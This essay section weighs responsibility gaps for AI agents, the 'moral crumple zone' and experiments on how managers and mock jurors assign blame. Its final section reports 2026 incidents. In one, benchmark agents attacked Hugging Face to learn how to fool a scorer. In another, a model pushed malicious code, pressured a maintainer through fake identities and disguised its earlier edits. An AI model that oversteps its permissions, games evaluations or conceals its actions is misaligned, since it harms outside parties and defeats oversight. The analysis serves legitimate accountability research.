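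Kiener (2022) assumes that some AI systems create gaps and asks whether people can bridge them at will, by taking responsibility. A director of B could tell the customer that the loss is B's to answer for, explain what happened and apologise, which would give the customer somebody to talk to. Punishing the director would still be unfair, but the customer may not want that.

### Many hands and the nearest human

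Often somebody is responsible for the harm but is hard to identify. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. Different companies supply the car, its digital systems and its machine learning, which uses data from other drivers. Different public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. After a crash, each can plausibly blame the others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds the case of an agent built on open-source code by developers all over the world, whom a victim might never trace.

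Imagining a complete record of what everybody did and knew is one way to tell the two problems apart. If the record would show that an engineer at A had noticed the fault and said nothing, there was no responsibility gap, only a missing record. If it would show that everyone had behaved reasonably, nobody was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would not separate the two problems so sharply. They think complex organisations can produce true gaps in culpability even without AI, for instance when many people each make a mistake too small to deserve much blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the present concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which at least keeps questions of knowledge apart from questions of control.

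AI systems could make responsibility easier to trace. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque because fear, memory and lack of time affect them. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which gives investigators evidence against a commander. The office agent's log would give B's customer similar evidence. But a log covers only what the agent did, and an investigator also needs to know what B's managers knew when they deployed the agent.

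Pressure to find a culprit can also lead people to blame the human nearest to an automated system for something that person could hardly control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". The human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself with an operator on board. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the car's sensing system had failed, but the legal process focused on the operator because it relied on a narrow idea of control. Some operators are careless and deserve part of the blame, but it is a mistake to consider only the operator when other people decided how the car would detect pedestrians and how much it would depend on one person staying alert.

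In the office example, the employee who typed the instruction is in this position, and so is anyone B asks to approve deletions. If B gives a reviewer ten minutes to check 4,000 folders, she has 0.15 seconds for each, so her approval would protect B's managers far more than it would protect the customer.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a condition they call "tracing", which would rule this out. For every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that others may hold them responsible for it, and be capable of carrying out that role. An approver with 0.15 seconds per folder is not capable of it. B could meet the condition by having the agent suggest 20 folders at a time to someone who knows the customers.

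Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one responsible party. He describes AI systems as parts of an "ecosystem" of people, organisations and technology. In a system that detects financial fraud, for example, a developer may be responsible for reducing bias, the developer's employer for providing working conditions that make this possible, and a financial regulator for saying what the system has to achieve. Stahl would keep all these duties and add a "meta-responsibility" for making them support one another, which requires clear boundaries, shared knowledge and rules that can adapt.

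Meta-responsibility would help with gaps in active responsibility. If A and B each assume that the other has dealt with safe deletion, neither is neglecting a duty it knows about, and the fault lies in how their duties fit together. But Stahl does not think an ecosystem can be responsible, since it has no awareness and cannot respond to praise or punishment. He leaves open whether someone should answer for the ecosystem as a whole. Without such a person or body, everyone could leave meta-responsibility to somebody else.

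### What a gap would prove

Even a real responsibility gap would not show that the model is responsible. The argument for gaps depends on the premise that the model is not responsible, because otherwise it would fill the gap. List's hurricane example illustrates the same point.

A responsibility gap gives slightly more support to calling the model an actor in function. Matthias's argument works only if something other than the operator determined what the machine did, and the functional view says much the same about AI agents. But this is a premise of the argument, so it cannot also count as evidence for the functional view. Someone who calls the model a component can describe the same facts as B installing a part whose behaviour nobody could fully predict.

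The argument is more useful to defendants. Its first two premises are close to the autonomy defence, in which a firm says it is not liable because it neither controlled nor foresaw what its agent did. Matthias concludes that such a firm is neither to blame nor liable, but the conclusion about liability follows only if liability requires fault. The law already makes people pay for some harms without fault, and a true gap is a good reason to do the same for AI agents, because under a fault-based rule the customer would bear the whole loss. If both the firm and the customer were careful, it seems fairer for the firm to pay, since it chose to take the risk and expected to profit from it.

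Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share DeBardeleben's doubt that settling who pays is enough. They add that a rich company may treat damages as a running cost, and that a firm that takes an outrageous risk and is lucky escapes liability. They would also want people inside A and B to have clear duties before anything goes wrong.

Sparrow's remedy, not using the system at all, makes sense where somebody must be able to answer personally for the result. He believes this is true of killing in war, but it is not true of deleting old files. In the careful version of the case, B should compensate the customer, explain what the agent did and change how the agent works, but it need not dismiss anyone.

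## What experiments show about calling an AI system an employee or blaming it

The objection to describing an AI agent as an actor is partly a prediction about people. DeBardeleben and Chowdhury expect someone who says that an agent "decided" to do something to pay less attention to whoever gave it the power to do so. In the case of the deleted folder, B's managers might check the agent's work less carefully if its name was on the organisation chart. The employee who typed the instruction might feel that the deletion was the agent's mistake rather than hers. If the customer sued, jurors might blame the agent and not shift that blame to B even after learning that the agent cannot owe anything.

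Researchers tested a version of each possibility in 2026. Some managers and jurors behaved as predicted, but people who imagined working with an AI accepted more of the blame than those who imagined working with a human.

### Earlier experiments on blaming machines

Older experiments, several of which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues review in their paper on mock jurors, gave mixed results. Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars in which a human and an automated driver shared control, and found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues (2021) put human and automated drivers in difficult situations and found that people blamed the automated ones more. Lima and colleagues (2023) asked who should pay when machines cause harm. Respondents held both developers and users responsible, and expected developers to pay more.

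Shank and DeSanti (2018) had people read stories based on real AI failures. Those who read about a moral violation thought worse of what the AI had done, but no worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Epstein and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing the wording itself, finding that describing an art-making AI system as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided responsibility for its work.

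### AI agents on organisation charts

Wiles and colleagues, of Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these managers, 31% said that their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their organisation includes AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does which work.

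Wiles and colleagues illustrate such a role with an invented finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and chases missing documents, but a human manager has to approve each payment. An executive at a logistics company told them about a real agent with a job description and performance targets.

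The 23% is a share of managers, not of firms, and large firms employ more managers. Of those who reported agents on the chart, 31% worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Some firms apparently put an agent on the chart and also call it a tool. Among managers with agents on the chart, 76% said that their organisation presents AI as a tool, compared with 56% of the others.

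### The same documents under three labels

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the managers to an experiment. They analysed the answers of 813 who completed it and passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to look for errors in up to five documents, which were job descriptions for those in human resources and budgets for those in finance. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but a random draw determined what each manager read about their origin:

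- **AI tool:** the manager had recently started using a generative AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
- **AI employee:** the author was "ALEX-3", an AI system that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee:** the author was "Alex", a recent hire with the same place on the chart.

The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct. Suppose a document contains ten errors and she flags five passages, four of them correctly. She has found 40% of the errors and 80% of her flags are right, so her score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

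Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Almost everyone said yes when the request didn't affect their rewards, so a second version of the question added reward tickets. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, each manager divided 100% of the accountability for the documents among herself, her team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

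On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers in the tool group found only about 41% of the errors, and those in the AI-employee group did no worse.

The answers about accountability were also similar. Managers assigned themselves about 59% of it when the author was a tool, 58% when it was an AI employee and 56% when it was a human employee. In each case, roughly another third went to the team and the AI together. Almost all of that third went to the team when the author was human, but nearly half of it went to the AI when the author was an AI employee. The label therefore affected who else received responsibility more than it affected how much the manager accepted.

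Wiles and colleagues had expected the label "AI employee" to matter mainly where it is credible. Managers whose own firms list AI agents on their organisation charts may take it seriously, while others may see it as just an odd phrase in an experiment. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of calling the AI an employee instead of a tool. The last column compares the effect in firms that list agents on their charts with the effect in firms that don't, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors that Wiles and colleagues report.

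| Outcome | All managers | Managers whose firms list AI agents on charts | Difference between the two kinds of firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | −0.3 | −6.9 | −8.4 (−16.0 to −0.8) |
| Asking for another reviewer, with tickets at stake | +2.2 | +22.1 | +25.1 (8.0 to 42.2) |
| Accountability the manager accepts | −1.5 | −9.3 | −9.8 (−20.1 to 0.4) |
| Accountability placed on the AI | +3.1 | +8.4 | +6.7 (−0.7 to 14.2) |

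In firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts, accuracy fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of managers asking for another reviewer rose from 50% to 72%.

These estimates are imprecise. Wiles and colleagues do not report how many of the 813 managers worked at such firms. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, there were about 187, or roughly 60 for each label. The intervals for both measures of accountability include zero, so the organisation chart may make no difference to either. The paper's charts use narrower 90% intervals, and at that level the interval for the manager's own share would run from −18.5 to −1.2, excluding zero. The paper also covers more than a dozen outcomes without describing any correction for multiple tests, and some differences of this size will appear by chance. The increase in requests for review is the result least likely to be due to chance.

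Another limitation is that the managers were randomly assigned to labels but not to firms. Managers with agents on their charts tended to work for larger organisations and to be less senior. Wiles and colleagues found that none of firm size, working in the technology industry or daily use of AI explained the pattern. The AI-employee label moved more accountability onto the AI in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees than in larger ones, even though agents on charts are more common in large firms. The paper does not report a similar check for seniority, although a junior manager may be quicker than a finance director to ask for a second opinion, whatever her firm's chart looks like.

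### What the label changed

The two versions also differed in who had produced the drafts. The manager had produced them herself using software in the tool version, while ALEX-3 had produced them in the AI-employee version. Managers who accepted less accountability for ALEX-3's budget may have been reacting to this difference rather than to the word "employee".

Although Alex, the human employee, also wrote the drafts alone, comparing ALEX-3 with Alex in the formal analysis isn't an independent way to separate the two explanations. Wiles and colleagues assume that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of firm, so this comparison gives exactly the same estimates of the difference between firms as comparing ALEX-3 with the tool.

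Their charts do not make this assumption and are more informative. In firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers reviewed Alex's documents about 5 points more accurately than the tool's, and ALEX-3's about 7 points less accurately than the tool's. This suggests that managers did not become less careful simply because a subordinate had done the work, though the evidence comes from the same small group.

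Wiles explains the effect with a comparison in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet sees it as her own, but if she started calling the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to believe Steve had made the mistake. Wiles describes managers who asked for another reviewer as "kicking it down the road".

That may be too harsh, because these managers had caught fewer errors and so had better reason to want help, and the ticket rule rewarded them for recognising this. By the study's measure, the AI-employee label made managers in firms with AI agents on their organisation charts more likely to ask for review when they needed it and to refrain when they didn't. This improvement was about 20 points larger than in other firms. A firm would still have to pay for a second reviewer, but a manager who knows she has checked badly and asks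 for help is less dangerous than one who signs off without asking.

Several accounts of the study leave out the average result. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that participants who believed an AI employee had written the work found fewer errors, without saying that this was true only in some firms. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* both say that people caught 18% fewer errors. The 18% may be the relative drop in the share of errors found, which fell by about 7 points from 37% in the March 2026 draft of the paper. A short summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, also omits the average. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* and HCAMag both report that the label hardly mattered to most managers.

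Rogelberg also writes that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs and trusted their employers less on AI. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. Managers at firms whose leaders call AI a teammate reported more worry and less trust, but that was a correlation in the survey, and leaders who talk this way may also be more likely to replace staff.

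The average result gives little reason to expect that managers at B would become careless at once if B named its agent "Records Clerk". The risk may grow as they get used to thinking of the agent as an employee.

### Blame that jurors cannot give to the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 US adults online and asked each to judge two of four invented lawsuits. In each lawsuit, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

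One case resembles that of the deleted folder. The owner of an electronics shop and the owner of a restaurant share a web server, which the shop owner manages. The shop owner ignores two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the server's password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belonged to the shop.

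Participants first learned three tests of legal fault, covering carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They assigned it some fault in 37% of judgments about the deleted shop data, but in under 10% of those about a man who damaged his kidneys by adding a fast to an AI's safe diet plan.

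The reasons people gave resemble the positions that philosophers and lawyers take. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the loss of the shop's data because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. This participant did not want to blame the company separately. Another said the AI could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed it, which is close to the component view, but still gave the AI 35% of the fault.

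### How blame leaks

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for what happens when blame that someone first gave to the AI ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways:

- **Absolute leakage** is the amount by which the victim's and user's shares rise once the AI is off the list. It is zero if the deployer takes the AI's whole share.
- **Proportional leakage** is the amount by which those shares rise beyond what they would if the three remaining parties kept their relative shares. It is zero if everybody's share grows by the same factor.

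In the example, three participants judged the same case, in which an AI system revealed parts of an author's unpublished novel. All three first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the other shares add up to 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 keeps them in proportion and brings the total to 100%. The table shows the two benchmarks and what the participants did.

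| Second division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | None |
| Benchmark: shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | 7.9 | 0 |
| Participant P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | None |
| Participant P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | About 0 |
| Participant P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17.1 |

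P167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 wrote that the people and the company involved should share it, and divided it in proportion to their existing shares. P033 gave the deployer none of it and took 10 points off the deployer's original share.

The three participants agreed completely about who was at fault until they had to leave out the AI. Their answers after that would affect how much the author recovers. If damages were $100,000 and a court reduced the award by the author's own share of fault, the author would receive $90,000 under P167's division and $75,000 under P033's. If each defendant owed only its own share and the user had no money, the author would collect $55,000 from the deployer under P167's division and $30,000 under P033's.

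Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of these (73%), allowing for rounding and small changes. Blame moved to the user alone in 31 of the 71, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This count excludes two judgments in which the AI had received all the fault, so there were no other shares to scale up.

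The 73% counts every point of blame that doesn't reach the deployer as a leak, so it depends on the view that the deployer should answer for the AI's share, as an employer does under vicarious liability. Someone who rejects that comparison could say that P099 did nothing odd. The 27% is better evidence of a bias, because in those judgments people moved blame towards the victim or user for no arithmetical reason. However, most judgments never blamed the AI, so the 27% is a share of a minority, and those 26 judgments make up about 7% of all the judgments that passed the checks.

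The user's role also matters. The restaurant owner was using the AI for his business and had given it the password to the server. Under the EU's AI Act he would probably count as a deployer, which makes him more like Firm B, while the company that built the system is more like Firm A. Defenders of the component view might not object if blame moved from the AI to him, since he had granted the access. B's customer would have more reason to worry about blame moving to the victim, which happened in 13 of the 26 judgments with proportional leakage.

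Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would protect the victim when blame shifts from the AI to a user who cannot pay. They acknowledge that it would not protect the victim when blame shifts only to the victim.

### Why people blamed the AI

How much fault participants gave the AI was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they thought AI systems have. At the end of the study, they rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Fault correlated at 0.12 with the ratings for planning and self-control and at 0.11 with the ratings for feelings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The intervals around both correlations included zero and stayed below 0.30.

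This is evidence against the idea that people blame a machine only if they imagine it is conscious. But participants rated the chatbots they knew, not the systems in the lawsuits, and about two-thirds gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feelings. With so little variation in these scores, a connection between them and blame would have been hard to find.

The question may have led to some of the blame. It listed the AI as a party alongside the company and the user, and participants had just learned three tests they could apply to it. Many people who would never have thought of blaming the AI may have done so because it was one of the options.

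The evidence for leakage has a similar problem, because every participant saw the AI on the list at first. The study had no group that divided fault among only the victim, deployer and user from the start. If such a group had given the deployer in the author's case 47% on average, then blaming the AI first would not have harmed the author when people like P099 also ended at 47%. If the group had given the deployer 55%, blaming the AI first would have left the author worse off. Without that comparison, the experiment shows how people revise an answer that included the AI, but not whether the option of blaming it leaves victims worse off.

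In a final stage, some participants learned about legal rules with a fault threshold, where a small change in fault can greatly change the amount owed. They rarely took advantage of this. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned about rules without one. One participant did cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's claim, while giving the same reasons as before.

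### Working alongside an AI

Unlike a juror, the employee who typed "clear out the old client folders" could bear some of the blame herself. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the opposite of the expectation that a person in her position would welcome an AI that can take the blame instead.

In four experiments, 1,801 people were given a story about a two-member team that handles loan applications at a lender. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. An internal investigation then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being on the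 team, and in others they judged a stranger.

| Mistake | Whose share | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | The participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | The participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | The participant's own | 56 | 45 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | A stranger called Jo | 64 | 55 |
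| Falsified client finances | Employee 1 | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Employee 1 | 65 | 54 |

In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants always held a person more responsible for a mistake when that person's partner was an AI than when the partner was human, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

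In the experiment in the top row, however, people still blamed the AI slightly more than themselves, giving themselves an average of 48 out of 100 and the AI 52. They blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a colleague. Their answers also varied much more with an AI partner, so the average may combine people who took nearly all the responsibility with others who took hardly any.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. In their view, people see an AI as working within limits that somebody else has set, and see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Participants did rate the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But they answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility, so someone who had just held Employee 1 mainly responsible might have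 rated him as more autonomous to be consistent.

The researchers also tested whether people hold an AI less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Participants saw less mind in the AI, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. The result is consistent with the weak correlations among the mock jurors. In both studies, beliefs about machine minds were less closely related to blame than people usually assume when they argue about anthropomorphic language.

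If perceived autonomy is the cause, the finding may not extend to the office agent. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority or when the human has to follow a fixed procedure. B's agent could delete files without asking anyone, and the employee could do little once it had started, so she might well blame it more than the bank employees blamed theirs. If she took the blame herself, she could become the moral crumple zone for a decision that B's managers made when they set the agent's permissions.

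### Whether the results conflict

Wiles and colleagues found that some managers accepted less accountability when the AI was called an "employee". Nyilasy and colleagues found that people accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI. Both findings can be true because Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person. For example, a manager would fit both findings if she accepted 60% of the responsibility for work done with an AI tool, 55% for an AI employee's work and 50% for a human employee's.

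The averages in the study of managers follow that order, at 59%, 58% and 56%, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex is the closest to the bank experiments. In the formal comparison, managers in firms without agents on charts accepted about 4 points more for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's. This is again the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would expect, but it could be chance. Managers in firms with agents on charts accepted about 6 points less for ALEX-3's work. That gap is between 15 and 16 points in the paper's graphs, which let the effect of the human label differ between the two kinds of firm. Any real conflict is in the firms with agents on charts, where the evidence comes from about 60 managers for each label.

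The situations differed too. The managers supervised ALEX-3 and had to approve its drafts, and nobody had told them that anything had gone wrong. They could also assign responsibility to their team or to the organisation's leaders. In the bank experiments the AI was a partner, an investigation had already found wrongdoing, and the scale covered only the human and the AI. A participant who blamed the bank for using an AI to assess loans could not say so, and may have moved the slider towards the human as the nearest substitute.

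People may hold an AI less responsible than a colleague by default, and a firm may be able to weaken this default by giving the AI a colleague's formal position. This explanation would fit both studies, but nobody has tested it directly. A researcher could repeat the bank experiment and tell half the participants that the AI has a job title, a manager and a place on the organisation chart.

### Real firms and real juries

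The managers in the experiment each reviewed five documents from a fictional subordinate they had no history with. A manager at B would learn over several months how often the agent makes mistakes, and she might face consequences for approving a bad deletion. That experience could make her more careful than the managers in the experiment, or less careful if the agent was right so often that she stopped checking.

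No researcher has varied the organisation chart. Firms that list agents on their charts chose to do so, and they may also train managers to delegate more or give managers more work to approve. To test the chart's effect, a company with many offices could list the same agent as an employee in a randomly chosen half of them, then compare how many of the agent's errors managers caught in each group. Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether removing an agent from a chart would help managers catch more errors.

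The mock jurors worked alone, from a description of about a paragraph, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to reach a verdict together. Other jurors might have talked a participant like P033 out of blaming the author, or P033 might have persuaded them. A real verdict form would not list the AI, so the verdict would not show any blame that jurors privately gave it. Even in a state such as California that bars the autonomy defence, B's lawyers could encourage jurors to think of the agent as a separate culprit by describing at length how surprising its behaviour was.

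None of the experiments separates the developer from the deployer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues leave that division to contracts between the companies, but those contracts would not settle what B's customer can claim. If both A and B were defendants, jurors would have another company to which they could assign the AI's share of the blame, and they might choose the one that trained the model over the one that gave it access to the files.

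The experiments also did not test the language that DeBardeleben and Chowdhury criticise most, the words people use to describe a failure afterwards. Wiles and colleagues introduced their label before the work began, and participants in the other two studies all read the same kind of neutral account. None of the studies compared readers told that an agent "went rogue" with readers told that it used a permission its deployer had granted.

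Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms make a named person responsible for each agent's work. This precaution is easy to take and would give B's customer someone to talk to. But they did not test managers who knew that ALEX-3 had a human owner, so it is unclear whether naming one would restore careful checking or just give managers one more person to leave the checking to.

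## The 2026 agent incidents described in both ways

In July 2026, two incidents led some people to say that AI agents had gone rogue and others to point to the access that people had given the agents. In both, agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked people and organisations that had no part in the test. OpenAI ran the first test on its own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the second on other companies' models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of the actions that AISI had not authorised.

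### What OpenAI chose

OpenAI's test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must use only that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel. It had trained the models, chosen the tasks and built the containment, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user.

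*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. The three investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

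OpenAI had already seen warning signs. By its own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents found a way to get administrator access to an internal store of software packages, where they were also leaving one another messages. On 4 July, their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability, moved to a clean copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day, agents were leaving messages there again.

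Many agents also had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these targets by mistake.

### What the agents did without direction

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to set up a message board or to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up any realistic chance of completing their own task so that the rest could learn from the result.

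The agents broke into another company mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the vulnerability, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had.

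The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One refused to join, another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

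### "Gone rogue" and the objection to it

The phrase "gone rogue" was in use by 22 July, when the Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) attributed the explanation to OpenAI. DeBardeleben objects that the phrase puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, the system kept pursuing the same objective after the containment failed. Calling it rogue suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model. DeBardeleben would rather ask how success on a benchmark turned into power over another company's systems.

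The transcripts support only part of this objection. An agent can go rogue by dropping its objective or by ignoring the limits on how it may pursue it. Most of the agents kept their objective, although the ones that sacrificed their own tasks arguably did not. The agents plainly ignored the limits, since their instructions allowed them only one vulnerability in one program.

DeBardeleben's conclusion still holds because it does not depend on the claim about objectives. Even if the agents had abandoned the benchmark and spent the week doing something unrelated on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI would still have launched them and restarted the experiments after an outage. Whether an agent went rogue is a question about its behaviour, separate from the question of who should have contained it.

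An investigation's choice of questions can shape its account in much the same way as its choice of words. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what the agents did, thought, concealed and coordinated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. The resulting account gives much more detail about the agents than about the people who ran them, although it includes the warnings before the restart.

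METR has also called for root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, The Decoder reports. Such an investigation would study the model, but its findings would be about what OpenAI had done.

| Description of the intrusion | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents went rogue | They organised themselves, knew that Hugging Face was off limits and told nobody | OpenAI gave many of them impossible tasks and restarted the tests after an outage |
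| OpenAI's test system failed | One company chose the models, tasks, filters and containment | Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but at least one refused |

The refusal is hard to explain by permissions alone, because that agent had reached the same board as the others and could have joined them. It may have refused by chance, since a language model can respond differently to similar situations, but an engineer who wanted more agents to refuse would need to find out whether it did.

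### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are.

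The defendant is the company, and the court can decide these claims without settling whether the agents meant anything by what they did. The accusation that OpenAI misled the public depends on what OpenAI said and whether it was true, and the agents' conduct serves only as evidence.

California's AB 316 would probably stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but OpenAI could still dispute that the harm was foreseeable. Describing the agents as actors could help it do so. A lawyer could emphasise that they built a message board, recruited volunteers and tried to outwit an imaginary scorer, which makes the episode sound like something nobody could have expected.

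Whether the incident was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Probably nobody could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. But OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were abusing the package store, and it had built containment because agents with hacking skills might reach other systems. Its repairs before the restart support both sides, since they show that it took some care and that it knew there was a problem.

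### A tester that had not trained the model

In the UK AISI incident, the developer and deployer were separate. AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran the test 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

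AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it could do as a trusted tester. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that, with internet access on and the filters off, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising".

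But these settings do not explain why the attacks came mostly from one model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. This comparison is rough, since weaker models may have lacked the skill to try. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the attacks either, because in some runs an agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

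AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. It says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. As the deployer, AISI had therefore relied on the developer's training to prevent social engineering. An ordinary customer might reasonably do that, but AISI has less of an excuse, because finding out where such training fails is part of its job.

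Several journalists described the incident as the model's doing. The Record wrote that Mythos 5 "decided on its own" to pursue the attack, soon after quoting AISI's admission that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* appeared under a headline that described agents as going "rogue" again. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quoted AISI's word "unsanctioned" but also described the models as going rogue. "Unsanctioned" is the better word because it implies that somebody was in charge of deciding what the agents could do.

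### "A severe form of dishonesty"

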